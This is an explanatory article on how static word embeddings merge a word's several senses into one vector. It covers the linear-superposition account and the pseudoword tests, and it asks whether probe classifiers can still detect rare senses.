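# Word senses in static word embeddings: how one vector merges them and whether probing can separate them

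## Ambiguous words and single-vector embeddings

A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers (a vector) learned from the words around it in a large collection of text. Static word embeddings, the simplest kind, are tables that give each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appears in. The vectors usually have between 50 and 1,000 entries, and the space they lie in is called the latent space. Words with similar meanings end up near each other in this space, so the vectors are useful for comparing words and as input to systems that classify text or find names. Newer language models have taken over most of this work, but static embeddings remain in use. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) released new English vectors and argued that static embeddings are still valuable for low-resource settings, models that need little computing power, and interpretability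 research.

Many words have more than one meaning, or sense, but a static embedding gives each word only one vector. "Apple" the fruit and "Apple" the company, for example, share a vector. This merging is called sense conflation. *From Word to Sense Embeddings* (Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2018), a survey, calls it the "meaning conflation deficiency". Latent-space probing is any reading or changing of a vector to find out what information it holds. For ambiguous words, probing is used to test whether the senses can still be separated after they have been merged.

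### How training produces the vectors

In the 1950s, several linguists noticed that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate the idea in *Speech and Language Processing* with the word "ongchoi". A reader who learns that ongchoi is delicious sauteed with garlic and superb over rice, and who has seen spinach and chard in similar sentences, will guess that it is a leafy green. Embedding algorithms automate this inference for every word in the vocabulary.

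The best-known of these algorithms is skip-gram with negative sampling, part of the software package word2vec. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) introduced negative sampling. The program stores two vectors for every word, both initially random: a word vector w, used when the word is the target, and a context vector c, used when it appears near another target. The program then moves through the text, taking each word in turn as the target. In "tablespoon of apricot jam, a", with "apricot" as the target and a window of two words on each side, it collects four true pairs, including (apricot, jam). For each true pair, it also draws a few noise words at random from the vocabulary, such as "Tolstoy" and "matrix", and pairs them with "apricot". Frequent words are more likely to be drawn, though somewhat less so than if the draw were proportional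 to their raw frequency.

The task is to tell true neighbours from noise. The program scores each pair by the dot product c · w, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and converts the score into a probability:

P(c is a true neighbour of w) = σ(c · w), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A large positive dot product gives a probability near 1, a large negative one a probability near 0. For one true neighbour and its noise words, the quantity to minimise is

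L = −log σ(c_true · w) − Σ log σ(−c_noise · w)

After each example the program nudges the vectors in the direction that lowers L. For the word vector, the nudge is

w ← w + η [ (1 − σ(c_true · w)) c_true − Σ σ(c_noise · w) c_noise ]

where η is a small step size. So w moves a little towards the context vector of the word that really stood beside it, and a little away from the context vectors of the noise words, with bigger moves where the prediction was worse. The context vectors move by the same logic. Two words that keep similar company receive similar nudges and drift together, even if they never occur in the same sentence. At the end most users keep the word vectors and throw the context vectors away, though some add the two.

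GloVe, the other widely used method, counts how often each pair of words occurs close together across the whole corpus. It then fits the vectors so that their dot products, plus a constant for each word, approximate the logarithms of those counts.

### Cosine similarity and nearest neighbours

The dot product is an awkward measure of likeness because it grows with the length of the vectors, and frequent words tend to have longer ones. The usual remedy is to divide by both lengths:

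cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

This is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Jurafsky and Martin calculate it from counts of how often three words occur near "pie", "data" and "computer" in Wikipedia. "Cherry" has the counts (442, 8, 2), "digital" (5, 1683, 1670) and "information" (5, 3982, 3325). The cosine is 0.996 between "digital" and "information" and 0.018 between "cherry" and "information".

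A word's nearest neighbours are the words whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to its own. In one set of GloVe vectors, the nearest neighbours of "frog" are "frogs", "toad" and "litoria", a genus of tree frogs. Listing the neighbours is the quickest way to see what a vector encodes, and it is usually the first step in examining an ambiguous word.

### Homonymy, polysemy and the number of senses

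Linguists distinguish homonymy, where unrelated meanings share a spelling, from polysemy in the strict sense, where the meanings are related. The "bank" that holds money and the "bank" of a river are homonyms, while "bank" the institution and "bank" the building it occupies are polysemous, as are "plum" the tree and "plum" the fruit. Embedding research often uses "polysemy" for both. In a later draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explicitly adopt this broad usage and keep "structured polysemy" for the related kind. "Apple" behaves like a homonym even though the company took its name from the fruit, because sentences about quarterly earnings have almost nothing in common with sentences about orchards.

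Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar report that about 83% of the 155,000 words in WordNet, a large electronic thesaurus of English, have a single listed sense. But frequent words tend to have more senses than rare ones, so ambiguity is much more common in running text than in the word list.

These counts also depend on how finely the person counting divides a word's meanings. WordNet gives the noun "bass" eight senses. Three concern fish or its flesh, and the other five concern low-pitched music: the range, the part, the singer, the voice and the instrument. Someone who only wants to distinguish fish from music needs just two senses.

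One test of whether a word has two senses is to force both uses into a single sentence. "Does Air France serve breakfast and Philadelphia?" sounds wrong, which suggests that "serve" has two senses there. Such tests work well on clear cases and poorly on others. The lexicographer Adam Kilgarriff compared four dictionaries for learners of English and collected words that the editorial teams had divided into senses differently. One example in *I don't believe in word senses* (Kilgarriff, 2008) is "bean", which may have one sense or two for the beans someone plants and the beans someone cooks. Speakers are unsure whether "Ellen bought some beans, and so did Harry" can mean that she bought seedlings and he bought his dinner. Kilgarriff found little evidence that tests of this kind settle the cases where intuition does not.

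His explanation starts with how lexicographers work. They collect examples of a word in use, group similar ones into clusters, and write a definition for each cluster. Whether to merge or split two clusters is a judgement, and often either choice would be just as good. A use gets its own entry if it is frequent enough and readers could not easily predict it from the other entries, and each dictionary sets those thresholds to suit its audience. On this view, a word has no true number of senses for an embedding to match, so anyone who tries to recover a word's senses from its vector has to say first which list of senses they mean. That is easy for "apple", but with "serve" or "bean" a method may seem to have failed when it has only divided the uses differently.

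### How one vector comes to carry several senses

Conflation follows from the update rule. When the program reaches "apple" in a recipe, it moves the vector for "apple" towards the context vectors of "pie" and "cinnamon". When it reaches "apple" in a report on computers, it moves the same vector towards those of "software" and "shares", without recording which kind of sentence led to each update.

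In a toy example with two-dimensional vectors, the context vector of "pie" is (2, 0) and that of "software" is (0, 2). Both stay fixed, noise words are left out, and the step size is 0.1. The vector for "apple" starts at (0.5, 0.5), where its cosine with each of the two is 0.71. One sentence with "pie" moves it to (0.55, 0.50), and nine sentences with "software" then move it to (0.55, 0.87). Its cosine is now 0.84 with "software" and 0.54 with "pie". The rarer sense still affects the vector, but the vector points mostly toward the more common sense. Real training uses hundreds of dimensions and also updates the context vectors, and the result is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors the separate senses would have had.

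Many embeddings discard capital letters, which could otherwise help distinguish "Apple" the company from the fruit. Carlson and colleagues lowercased their training text, so the two senses share one of the 1.29 million rows in their table, built from Wikipedia and newswire. Keeping the capitals would help with some company names, but not with "plant", "rock" or "right".

An ambiguous word's single vector can have neighbours related to different senses of the word. Neelakantan, Shankar and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Non-parametric Estimation of Multiple Embeddings per Word in Vector Space*, trained an ordinary skip-gram model on a 2010 copy of Wikipedia, nearly a billion words long, and listed the five nearest neighbours of several ambiguous words. For "apple" they were "blackberry", "macintosh", "acorn", "pear" and "plum". This list mixes the fruit and computer company senses, and two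 of the neighbours are ambiguous in the same way as "apple", since BlackBerry was also a phone maker and Acorn a computer maker.

For other words, the neighbours reflected only one sense. The neighbours of "fox" were "abc", "nbc", "soapnet", "espn" and "kttv", all related to television, and those of "rock" were all related to music. The training text also contained the animal sense of "fox", since a variant of the model with several vectors per word, trained on the same corpus, produced one vector for "fox" near "beaver", "wolf" and "moose". A list of five neighbours can therefore omit a sense entirely, and the omission is weak evidence that the sense is missing from the vector.

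Ambiguity also has a weaker effect that is visible only in averages. *What Company Do Semantically Ambiguous Words Keep?* (Beekhuizen, Milić and colleagues, 2018) compared 429 homonyms, 429 polysemous words (those with several related senses) and 429 words with one sense, matched as closely as possible on frequency, length and similar properties. In both word2vec and GloVe, the ambiguous words were farther from their 20 nearest neighbours than the unambiguous ones were, as one would expect if their vectors lay between topics. Homonyms and polysemous words did not differ on this measure, but they did differ in their distance from their own dictionary definitions. Words with one sense were closest to their definitions and homonyms were farthest. The differences were at most a few hundredths of cosine distance, too small to show whether any single word is ambiguous.

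### How "right" draws "left" and "wrong" together

Conflating a word's senses also distorts the positions of other words. *PolyLM* (Ansell, Bravo-Marquez and Pfahringer, 2021) gives the example of "right", which is the opposite of "left" in one sense and of "wrong" in another. Embeddings tend to place opposites close together because they occur in the same kinds of sentence, so "left" and "wrong" both end up near "right". This puts them unreasonably close to each other, even though they have little to do with each other.

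Geometry accounts for part of this. The angle between two vectors can never exceed the sum of the angles each makes with a third:

angle(left, wrong) ≤ angle(left, right) + angle(right, wrong)

Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, rewrites the rule in terms of cosines. If a is the cosine between "left" and "right" and b the cosine between "right" and "wrong", then

cos(left, wrong) ≥ ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

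How much this forces depends heavily on how close the two pairs are. Taking a and b as equal:

| Cosine of "right" with each word | Angle | Lowest possible cosine of "left" with "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 37° | 0.28 |
| 0.7 | 46° | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | 60° | −0.50 |

If "left" and "wrong" each have a cosine of 0.9 with "right", they must be similar to each other. At 0.7 they could be orthogonal, and at 0.5 the rule hardly constrains them. The first term of the formula, ab, is still informative because it is the cosine that "left" and "wrong" would have if "right" were the only thing they had in common. With both cosines at 0.5, it is 0.25. Training can push the two words further apart than that, but only by offsetting the similarity they share through "right".

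Skip-gram gives "right" a single context vector as well as a single word vector. "Left" and "wrong" both often appear near "right" in text. Each time one of them does, the update moves that word's vector towards the same context vector, whichever sense of "right" the sentence used.

Researchers had described the effect before, using other words. Neelakantan and colleagues noted that "plant" draws "pollen" and "refinery" together, and Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar noted that "mouse" does the same to "rat" and "screen". People's judgements of meaning can violate the triangle inequality, since they find "left" close to "right" and "right" close to "wrong" but don't find "left" at all close to "wrong". Distances between vectors must satisfy the inequality, so a table with one point per word cannot fully reproduce that pattern and distorts it. The survey reverses this when it says that conflation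 violates the inequality.

To demonstrate this, Ansell and colleagues trained their model twice, once with one vector per word and once with eight for each of the more common words, and plotted both versions. "Left" and "wrong" are closer together with single vectors than with multiple vectors, and "right" and "east" are farther apart. The plots reduce many dimensions to two with a method that distorts distances, so they illustrate the effect but do not measure it.

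Contextual language models such as BERT compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word. In an example from *From Word Types to Tokens and Back* (Apidianaki, 2023), the "bug" in a bowl of soup and the "bug" in a program get different vectors. These models still begin by looking up each token, a word or piece of a word, in a fixed embedding table, where its senses share one vector.

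## Working out what the single vector contains

Training pulls an ambiguous word's vector towards the contexts of all its senses, so the finished vector must be a blend of some kind. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, proposed a formula for the blend. Suppose someone labelled every occurrence of "tie" in the corpus by hand, as tie1 for the article of clothing, tie2 for a drawn match and tie3 for the physical act, and then trained a vector for each label as if it were a separate word. These are the sense vectors. According to the formula, the ordinary vector for "tie" is approximately a weighted sum of them, also called a linear superposition:

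v_tie ≈ α₁ v_tie1 + α₂ v_tie2 + α₃ v_tie3

Arora and colleagues' linearity assertion is that a word's vector is approximately a weighted sum of its sense vectors, with no negative weights. The version of their paper published in 2018 also derives the weights. Under their assumptions, the weight of a sense is its dominance, meaning its share of the word's occurrences.

The training procedure does not make it obvious that the vectors for a word's senses would add up to the word's vector. Skip-gram puts every dot product through the nonlinear function σ, and GloVe fits logarithms of counts. Following Karkada and colleagues (2025), *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) describes word embedding models as learning the strongest patterns in a table of values close to pointwise mutual information. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of the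 ratio between how often two words occur together and how often they would by chance. Merging two senses adds their counts, but the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms, so adding the counts does not by itself imply adding the vectors.

### A model in which topics emit words

The explanation starts from a simplified account of how text comes about. At each point in a text there is something the writer is talking about, and Arora and colleagues represent it by a topic vector c in the same space as the word vectors. In the original form of the model, the topic vector drifts slowly as the text goes on, so neighbouring words come from nearly the same topic. The topic determines how likely each word is:

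P(w | c) = exp(c · v_w) / Z_c

Dividing by Z_c, the sum of exp(c · v) over the whole vocabulary, makes the probabilities add up to 1. When c points towards clothing, "shoe", "jacket" and "tie" have large dot products with it and come up often. If one word's dot product with c is 2 higher than another's, that word is about 7.4 times as likely to appear.

To prove anything about word senses, the team needed a slightly different version with four assumptions:

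- Each window of n words has a single topic vector, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero. Its covariance matrix Σ records how much topics vary in each direction.
- Given the topic, the n words are independent of one another.
- Word probabilities follow the exponential formula above.
- Z_c depends almost entirely on the length of c, and is close to Z exp(|c|²) for some constant Z. Roughly speaking, this requires word vectors to spread fairly evenly in all directions, so that no topic has far more words near it than another.

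Unlike real text, the model has no grammar or word order, because it assumes words are independent. "Pie apple" is therefore as likely as "apple pie". Words such as "the" appear whatever the topic is, so the team gave frequent words less weight when averaging contexts in their experiments. The Gaussian assumption is used mostly because it makes the most likely topic easy to calculate.

### Theorem 1: from contexts to a word vector

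Take every window that contains a word w, average the vectors of the words in each window, and then average the results over all the windows. Call the final average u_w. Theorem 1 states that

v_w ≈ A u_w

where A is a matrix that is the same for every word. In other words, a single linear map turns a word's average context into its vector.

The proof estimates the topic in two ways. If all anyone knows about a window is that it contains w, Bayes' rule gives an average topic of (Σ⁻¹ + 2I)⁻¹ v_w, where I is the identity matrix. If they know all n words, the average topic is (Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹ times the sum of the n word vectors. Averaging the second estimate over all windows that contain w must give the first. Setting the two equal and solving for v_w gives

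A = n (Σ⁻¹ + 2I)(Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹

Along a direction in which topics have variance λ, the matrix A multiplies a vector by (n + 2nλ) / (1 + 2nλ), where n is the number of words in the window. For a window of 20 words, this factor is about 1.05 when λ is 10 and about 14.6 when λ is 0.01. Directions in which topics vary a lot therefore shrink relative to the others, and these tend to be the directions of very common words. In an example from the paper, the team sorted 1,000 windows containing "access" into five clusters. The words nearest to the centre of one cluster were "and", "a", "to" and "the". After the team applied A to the centre, the nearest words were "access", "accessible", "allowing" and "provide".

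The theorem concerns the vectors in the model, but the paper also argues that the vectors GloVe and word2vec learn are a fixed linear transformation of these. A linear transformation preserves weighted sums, so the argument also applies to the learned vectors.

To test Theorem 1, the team took GloVe vectors and sampled paragraphs from Wikipedia. They averaged the 20-word windows around each word's occurrences, fitted the linear map A on two thirds of the words, and used it to predict the vectors of the remaining third. The average cosine between predicted and actual vectors was 0.94 with 250,000 paragraphs and 0.96 with a million. Without A, it was about 0.58. This is strong evidence that the linear map exists, even though real text violates the assumptions used to derive it. But most words in such a test need not be ambiguous, so the result provides little direct evidence about senses.

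### Theorem 2: from sense vectors to a word vector

Once Theorem 1 is in place, the step to senses is short. Suppose 30% of the occurrences of "apple" mean the fruit and 70% mean the company. The average over all windows is then 0.3 times the average over the fruit windows plus 0.7 times the average over the company windows. That is simple arithmetic and needs no model of language. Applying A to both sides gives

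v_apple ≈ A u_apple = 0.3 A u_fruit + 0.7 A u_company ≈ 0.3 v_fruit + 0.7 v_company

If the two senses occur f₁ and f₂ times, their weights are f₁ / (f₁ + f₂) and f₂ / (f₁ + f₂). According to the theorem, the gap between the learned vector and this weighted sum goes to zero as the corpus grows.

The derivation also implicitly assumes that the vectors of all other words stay fixed when the labelled senses get their own vectors, since otherwise the contexts would change too. It also assumes that the corpus is long enough for the averages to stabilise, which is a problem for a sense with only a dozen occurrences. The theorem allows related senses, so it should apply to "plum" the tree and "plum" the fruit as much as to "apple". The weights are its least reliable part, since an earlier version of the paper reported that learned vectors give rare senses more than their share of the weight.

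### A worked "apple"

Suppose the sense vectors have two dimensions, with fruit = (1, 0) and company = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.6. With shares of 0.3 and 0.7,

apple = 0.3 × (1, 0) + 0.7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.72, 0.56)

This vector has length 0.91. Its cosine is 0.72 / 0.91 ≈ 0.79 with the fruit sense and 0.88 / 0.91 ≈ 0.96 with the company sense.

The company vector alone has a cosine of 0.6 with fruit, so most of the 0.79 comes from the similarity between the two senses. This makes 0.79 weaker evidence of the fruit sense than it looks. The table shows what happens as the fruit sense becomes rarer.

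| Share of fruit occurrences | "Apple" vector | Cosine with fruit | Cosine with company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.80, 0.40) | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | (0.72, 0.56) | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | (0.64, 0.72) | 0.66 | 0.997 |
| 0.05 | (0.62, 0.76) | 0.63 | 0.999 |
| 0 | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.60 | 1 |

At a share of 0.05, the fruit sense raises the cosine by only 0.03 compared with a word that never means the fruit. If the weights follow the shares, a rare sense changes the vector so little that noise in a real embedding can easily hide it.

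Anyone who has both sense vectors can calculate their weights. Only the company sense contributes to the second coordinate, so its weight is 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.7, which leaves 0.72 − 0.42 = 0.3 for the fruit sense. Without the sense vectors, this is impossible because (0.72, 0.56) is also the average of (0.96, 0.28) and (0.48, 0.84), and can be split in infinitely many other ways. Arora and colleagues point out that even knowing the weights would not determine the sense vectors. Their solution, sparse coding, also uses the vectors of all the other words.

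### Tests with pseudowords

Labelling every occurrence of many words by hand would take too long, so the team tested Theorem 2 with pseudowords. A pseudoword is an artificial ambiguous word made by replacing two words with one token. If "banana" and "door" both become "bananadoor", the true sense vectors are the vectors "banana" and "door" had before the merger, and each sense's share can be calculated from the counts of the two words.

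The team trained word vectors on Wikipedia, then merged random pairs of words into pseudowords in the text. They trained vectors for the pseudowords on this altered text, keeping the other words' vectors fixed, and compared each learned vector with the weighted sum that Theorem 2 predicts. They did this with both GloVe and SN, their own embedding method.

| Pairs merged | GloVe, cosine | GloVe, relative error | SN, cosine | SN, relative error |
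|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 30,000 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The relative error is the squared distance between the two vectors divided by the squared length of the vector. An error of 0.29 means that the distance is about √0.29 = 0.54 of the vector's length, and an error of 0.51 means about 0.71. Both distances are large. Direction explains only part of the 0.29 error, since two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.91 would have an error of just 0.18. The learned vectors must also differ in length from the predicted ones. So with few pairs, the formula gets the direction roughly right but is noticeably worse at the exact position.

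The decline at 30,000 pairs is less damaging than it looks. The vocabulary had 68,430 words, so merging 30,000 pairs would affect almost nine words in ten. Nearly every context word would then be ambiguous too, making ambiguity much more common than in ordinary language. The drop for SN at 1,000 pairs is harder to explain this way, because those pairs involve only about 3% of the vocabulary.

A high average cosine can also hide the loss of the rarer word. If one word is ten times as common as its partner and their vectors are orthogonal, the predicted sum has a cosine of 0.995 with the common word's vector. A learned vector that had lost the rare word entirely would still score about 0.995 on that pair.

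The neighbours of pseudowords are also more scattered than those of real ambiguous words. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) compared them in word2vec embeddings of two corpora, using the neighbour-distance measure of Beekhuizen and colleagues. The average distance was 0.28 and 0.32 for natural homonyms in the two corpora, and 0.36 and 0.40 for pseudowords. Success with pseudowords made from random word pairs therefore may not carry over to real words whose senses share contexts.

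### Tests with real words

For real words, Arora and colleagues used WordNet as a substitute for hand labelling. They averaged the vectors of the words in each sense's definition and example sentences, then applied A to get an approximate sense vector. If the linearity assertion is right, the word's vector should lie close to the span of its sense vectors, which is the set of all their weighted sums. The cosine between the word vector and the span averaged 0.72 to 0.76, depending on the embedding.

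Chance alone would give a much lower cosine, about 0.1 for three senses in 300 dimensions. On average, a random vector in d dimensions has a fraction k/d of its squared length inside the span of k random directions. Here that fraction is 3/300 = 0.01, and the cosine is about √0.01 = 0.1.

That baseline is too easy to beat, because the vectors for words and definitions don't point in random directions. Any text about fruit will produce a vector fairly close to "apple", so one good definition of the main sense could account for most of the score even if the other senses contribute nothing. Example sentences also often contain the word itself, and unless someone removes it, its own vector becomes part of the sense vectors. Words with more senses also score higher by chance, since ten random directions would already give a cosine of 0.18. A fairer comparison would use the senses of a different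 word on a similar topic, or only the word's most common sense.

The test is also looser than Theorem 2. It allows any weights, including negative ones, so it cannot show that the weights match the shares. Even with this freedom, a cosine of 0.72 puts only about half of the vector's squared length inside the span. Some of the other half may be missing because WordNet's definition and sentence or two are a poor substitute for thousands of real contexts. The result fits the claim, but it would also fit a vector made up mostly of one sense and a good deal of something else.

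A recent experiment provides an indirect check on much more text. Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?*, trained skip-gram on 2.46 billion words of Wikipedia, once with plain words and once with part-of-speech tags, so that "run" the verb and "run" the noun got separate vectors. They then averaged each word's tagged vectors, weighted by how often each tagged form occurred. This average is the sum in Theorem 2, with parts of speech in place of senses, so it should behave much like the plain vector if the theorem holds.

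On SimVerb-3500, a set of 3,500 verb pairs that people have rated for similarity, the averaged vectors scored almost the same as the plain ones. With 300 dimensions and a window of one word on each side, the correlation with the human ratings was 0.337 for the averaged vectors and 0.341 for the plain ones. With a window of five words, it was 0.282 and 0.281. The tagged verb vectors beat the plain ones by 0.029 and 0.024, so averaging removed almost all the benefit of separating the verbs. On MEN, a set of 3,000 pairs with several parts of speech, the averaged vectors scored 0.014 to 0.020 below the plain ones. Xue and colleagues were interested in whether the vectors should stay separate, and their evidence is only suggestive for the linearity claim. Two vectors can get the same score while pointing in different directions, and tagging also changed the context words, which Theorem 2 holds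 fixed.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) extend the idea to language models in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. They argue that a model with far more tokens than dimensions has to build the vectors it uses to score possible next tokens from a smaller set of shared directions. They tested "Apple" with descriptions that never name it, such as one about the fruit in the story of Newton and gravity. A classifier that compared activations inside Llama 3 8B with a single "Apple" vector reached 69% accuracy on a mixed set of fruits and companies, compared with 65.7% when it used separate vectors for "Fruit apple" and "Company Apple". They conclude that both meanings coexist in the one vector. The comparison only weakly supports this conclusion, because merging the two classes also makes the task easier by removing the need to tell the two apples apart.

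### Does a single vector ignore polysemy?

The linearity claim bears on an older disagreement about what a single vector can do. Neelakantan and colleagues complained at the start of their paper that using one vector per word means "ignoring polysemy and thus jeopardizing their usefulness for downstream tasks". Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar also wrote that the approach ignores that words can have several meanings. On this view, each sense should have its own vector.

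In *Quantum Mathematics in Artificial Intelligence*, Widdows, Kitto and Cohen (2021) reject the argument that words need separate sense vectors because a single vector cannot hold several meanings. They trace the mistake to thinking of a vector as a point, which in Euclid's definition has no parts. A vector is also an arrow, which can be the sum of other arrows, just as a sound wave is a single function that Fourier analysis can break down into pure tones. They write the vector for "suit" as the sum of a lawsuit vector and a garment vector. As evidence that a word's vector contains such parts, they cite search experiments in which subtracting the component along an unwanted meaning removed documents about that meaning. They still consider the work on separate sense vectors valuable.

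The two sides are partly talking about different things. Training never distinguishes a word's senses, and nothing in the finished table marks how many senses a word has or what they are, but the vector can still carry information about them. Recent authors tend to accept this last point with some caution. *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (Plisiecki, 2026), for example, describes polysemy as "often linearly superposed" in static embeddings, so that additional modelling can sometimes recover the senses.

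Splitting a word vector into senses is harder than splitting a sound wave into pure tones. Fourier analysis works because the pure tones are known in advance, but a word vector comes with no such list of parts. The vector alone can be split in infinitely many ways, so knowing that it has parts is not enough to identify the senses. In the "suit" example, the person searching supplies the missing information by naming the unwanted meaning.

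Widdows and colleagues also compare a word vector to a quantum particle in a superposition of states. Svozil (2025), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, explains why a frequency-weighted sum of senses is not a quantum superposition. The weights in the sum are ordinary frequencies that add up to 1, whereas quantum amplitudes are complex numbers whose squared magnitudes add up to 1. The relative phases of the amplitudes can change the results of later measurements, and word embeddings have no equivalent of this effect. The argument that vectors can have parts does not depend on the analogy, because it uses only ordinary vector addition. Widdows and colleagues ask whether "vector logic" would be a better name than "quantum logic" for the methods they describe.

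The density matrix from quantum theory is a closer match for an ambiguous word, and it shows what a single vector loses. Physicists use it to describe a collection of particles in different states, and Widdows and colleagues discuss it as an example of something one vector cannot represent. Multiplying each sense vector of "apple" by itself gives a table of the products of its entries, and the average of these tables, weighted by the senses' shares, is the density matrix for the word. With the fruit and company vectors from before, its rows are (0.55, 0.34) and (0.34, 0.45). For a word with only one sense and the vector (0.72, 0.56), the rows would be (0.52, 0.40) and (0.40, 0.31). The two matrices differ, but a static embedding stores (0.72, 0.56) in both cases. A probe needs other information, such as the vectors of other words or a set of labelled examples, to determine whether that vector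 stands for one sense or two.

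## Testing whether a particular sense is present in a vector

A researcher can use labelled examples to test for one sense at a time. To find out whether the vector for "apple" contains a food sense, they train a classifier on the vectors of many other words to distinguish those with a food sense from those without. This is called a probe classifier, or probe. If it works on words that were not in its training set, the vectors must hold some information about the food sense. The researcher then applies the probe to "apple".

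*Intrinsic Subspace Evaluation of Word Embedding Representations* (Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze, 2016) tests whether a sense can be detected in a vector, using an artificial language with three-word sentences. Some words appeared only between words of types a and b, others only between types c and d, and five ambiguous words appeared in both settings. A linear classifier was trained on all the other words, then tested on whether it identified the five as words that could occur between c and d. With skip-gram vectors, it was close to 100% accurate even when this use made up only a quarter of a word's occurrences. With vectors calculated directly from co-occurrence counts, it missed every ambiguous word once the share fell to about 35%. The conditions were easy because the contexts contained no noise and even the rarer use of each word had about 250 examples.

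### Labels from Wikipedia links

In *Probing for Semantic Classes* (2019), Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues moved the test to real text. They needed a corpus with a sense label on each noun, but the hand-labelled ones were too small to train good embeddings, so they took labels from Wikipedia's links. A mention of "apple" that links to the page on the fruit gets the class "food", and one that links to the company's page gets "organization".

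The team reduced an existing scheme's 113 types of Wikipedia page to 34 broad classes, such as person, location, disease and living thing, because the finer types produced too many false labels. Karl Marx, for example, counts as both an author and a politician, so every mention of him would carry both labels, although few sentences are about both roles. The team also gave linked mentions their own token, so that labelled and unlabelled uses of "apple" would not mix. They kept only sentences with at least one label, which left 550 million words.

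Next, they listed the classes that each word had anywhere in the corpus. About 276,000 words had at least one class, and these averaged 1.24 classes per word. The probing dataset, WIKI-PSE, contains every word with more than one class and an equal number of words with a single class, split into 44,250 training words and 44,250 test words.

The team trained three kinds of vector on this corpus:

- Ordinary word vectors, with one vector for all labelled mentions of "apple".
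- Equal-weight sums. The team replaced each mention with a token for its class, such as "apple-food" or "apple-organization", trained sense vectors for these tokens, and added up the sense vectors of each word.
- Frequency-weighted sums of the same sense vectors, with each sense weighted by its share of the word's mentions, as in Theorem 2.

### Three kinds of probe

Each class has its own probe, which takes only a vector as input and outputs yes or no. For "apple", the food and organization probes should both output yes, and the other 32 should output no. The team compared three types of classifier.

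Logistic regression is the simplest of the three classifiers. It calculates a score d · v + b from the vector v and predicts that the sense is present if the score is positive. Training sets the direction d and the constant b, which define a flat boundary in the space. A nearest-neighbour classifier uses the classes of the training words closest to v, without learning a boundary. A small neural network with one hidden layer can learn a curved boundary.

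The team measured success with F1, which combines precision (the share of yes answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true classes that the probes find):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the probes output "organization" and "location" for "apple", precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. The scores below pool all words and classes, and are for 400-dimensional vectors trained with a version of skip-gram that takes word order into account.

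| Vector | Logistic regression | Nearest neighbours | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Ordinary word vector | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Frequency-weighted sum | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Assigning classes at random, in proportion to how common they are, gives 0.27. This is a weak baseline, but 0.79 is far above it. Pooling also gives common classes, such as person and location, more weight than rare ones.

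The neural network consistently performed best, and Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues conclude that linear probes are insufficient for this purpose. That seems too strong, since logistic regression comes within 0.03 of the network on ordinary vectors. A more flexible probe can also learn more of the task by itself, which is a general concern about probe classifiers.

Logistic regression did better with larger vectors, but nearest neighbours did worse. With plain skip-gram, the five nearest neighbours of a word covered 1.42 times as many classes at 400 dimensions as at 200. The team's explanation is that larger vectors have room for the peculiarities of individual words, and these affect which words are close together. A word's neighbours can therefore become a worse guide to its classes even as its vector holds more information about them.

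Much larger training corpora did not help. On a harder subset of words, the network scored 0.69 with public GloVe vectors trained on 6 billion words, compared with 0.72 for the team's own ordinary vectors and 0.77 for the equal-weight sums. But the comparison favours the team's vectors because they come from the same linked mentions that supplied the labels, whereas the GloVe vector for "apple" reflects all kinds of uses, in different proportions.

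### Why probes miss rare senses

Most of the senses the probes miss have low dominance, meaning they make up a small share of the word's occurrences. With ordinary vectors, recall falls sharply once a sense's share drops below about 30%. With frequency-weighted sums, the sharp fall begins at about 40%. With equal-weight sums, the probes still find about 90% of senses that have a 30% share.

Theorem 2 helps to explain why a threshold would appear. If a word's vector is a weighted sum of its sense vectors, with weights that add up to 1, then its score on a linear probe is the same weighted average of the senses' scores. Suppose the food probe gives the fruit sense of "apple" a score of +2 and the company sense −1. If the fruit sense has a share p, the score for "apple" is

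2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

The score is positive only when p, the fruit sense's share of the vector, is greater than one third. At a share of 0.5 the score is +0.5 and the probe detects the fruit sense, but at 0.3 the score is −0.1 and the probe misses it. These scores are invented, and a neural network need not follow this rule, but any probe has a weaker signal to detect as the fruit sense contributes less to the vector.

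The neural network's F1 is 0.84 when the sum weights a word's senses equally and 0.76 when it weights them by frequency. Both sums combine the same sense vectors into one vector of the same size, so only the weights differ. If one vector were too small to hold several senses, the equal-weight sums would do badly too. The main problem is therefore the low weight that rare senses receive. Equal-weight sums are only a diagnostic tool, because calculating them requires senses that are already labelled.

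Ordinary vectors score between the two sums, which suggests that training gives rare senses more weight than their share of occurrences but less than equal weight. This fits what Arora and colleagues found. The evidence is indirect, because an F1 score does not measure the weights. The labelled corpus also separated the senses of the context words, so the sense vectors differ from ordinary vectors in more than their weights.

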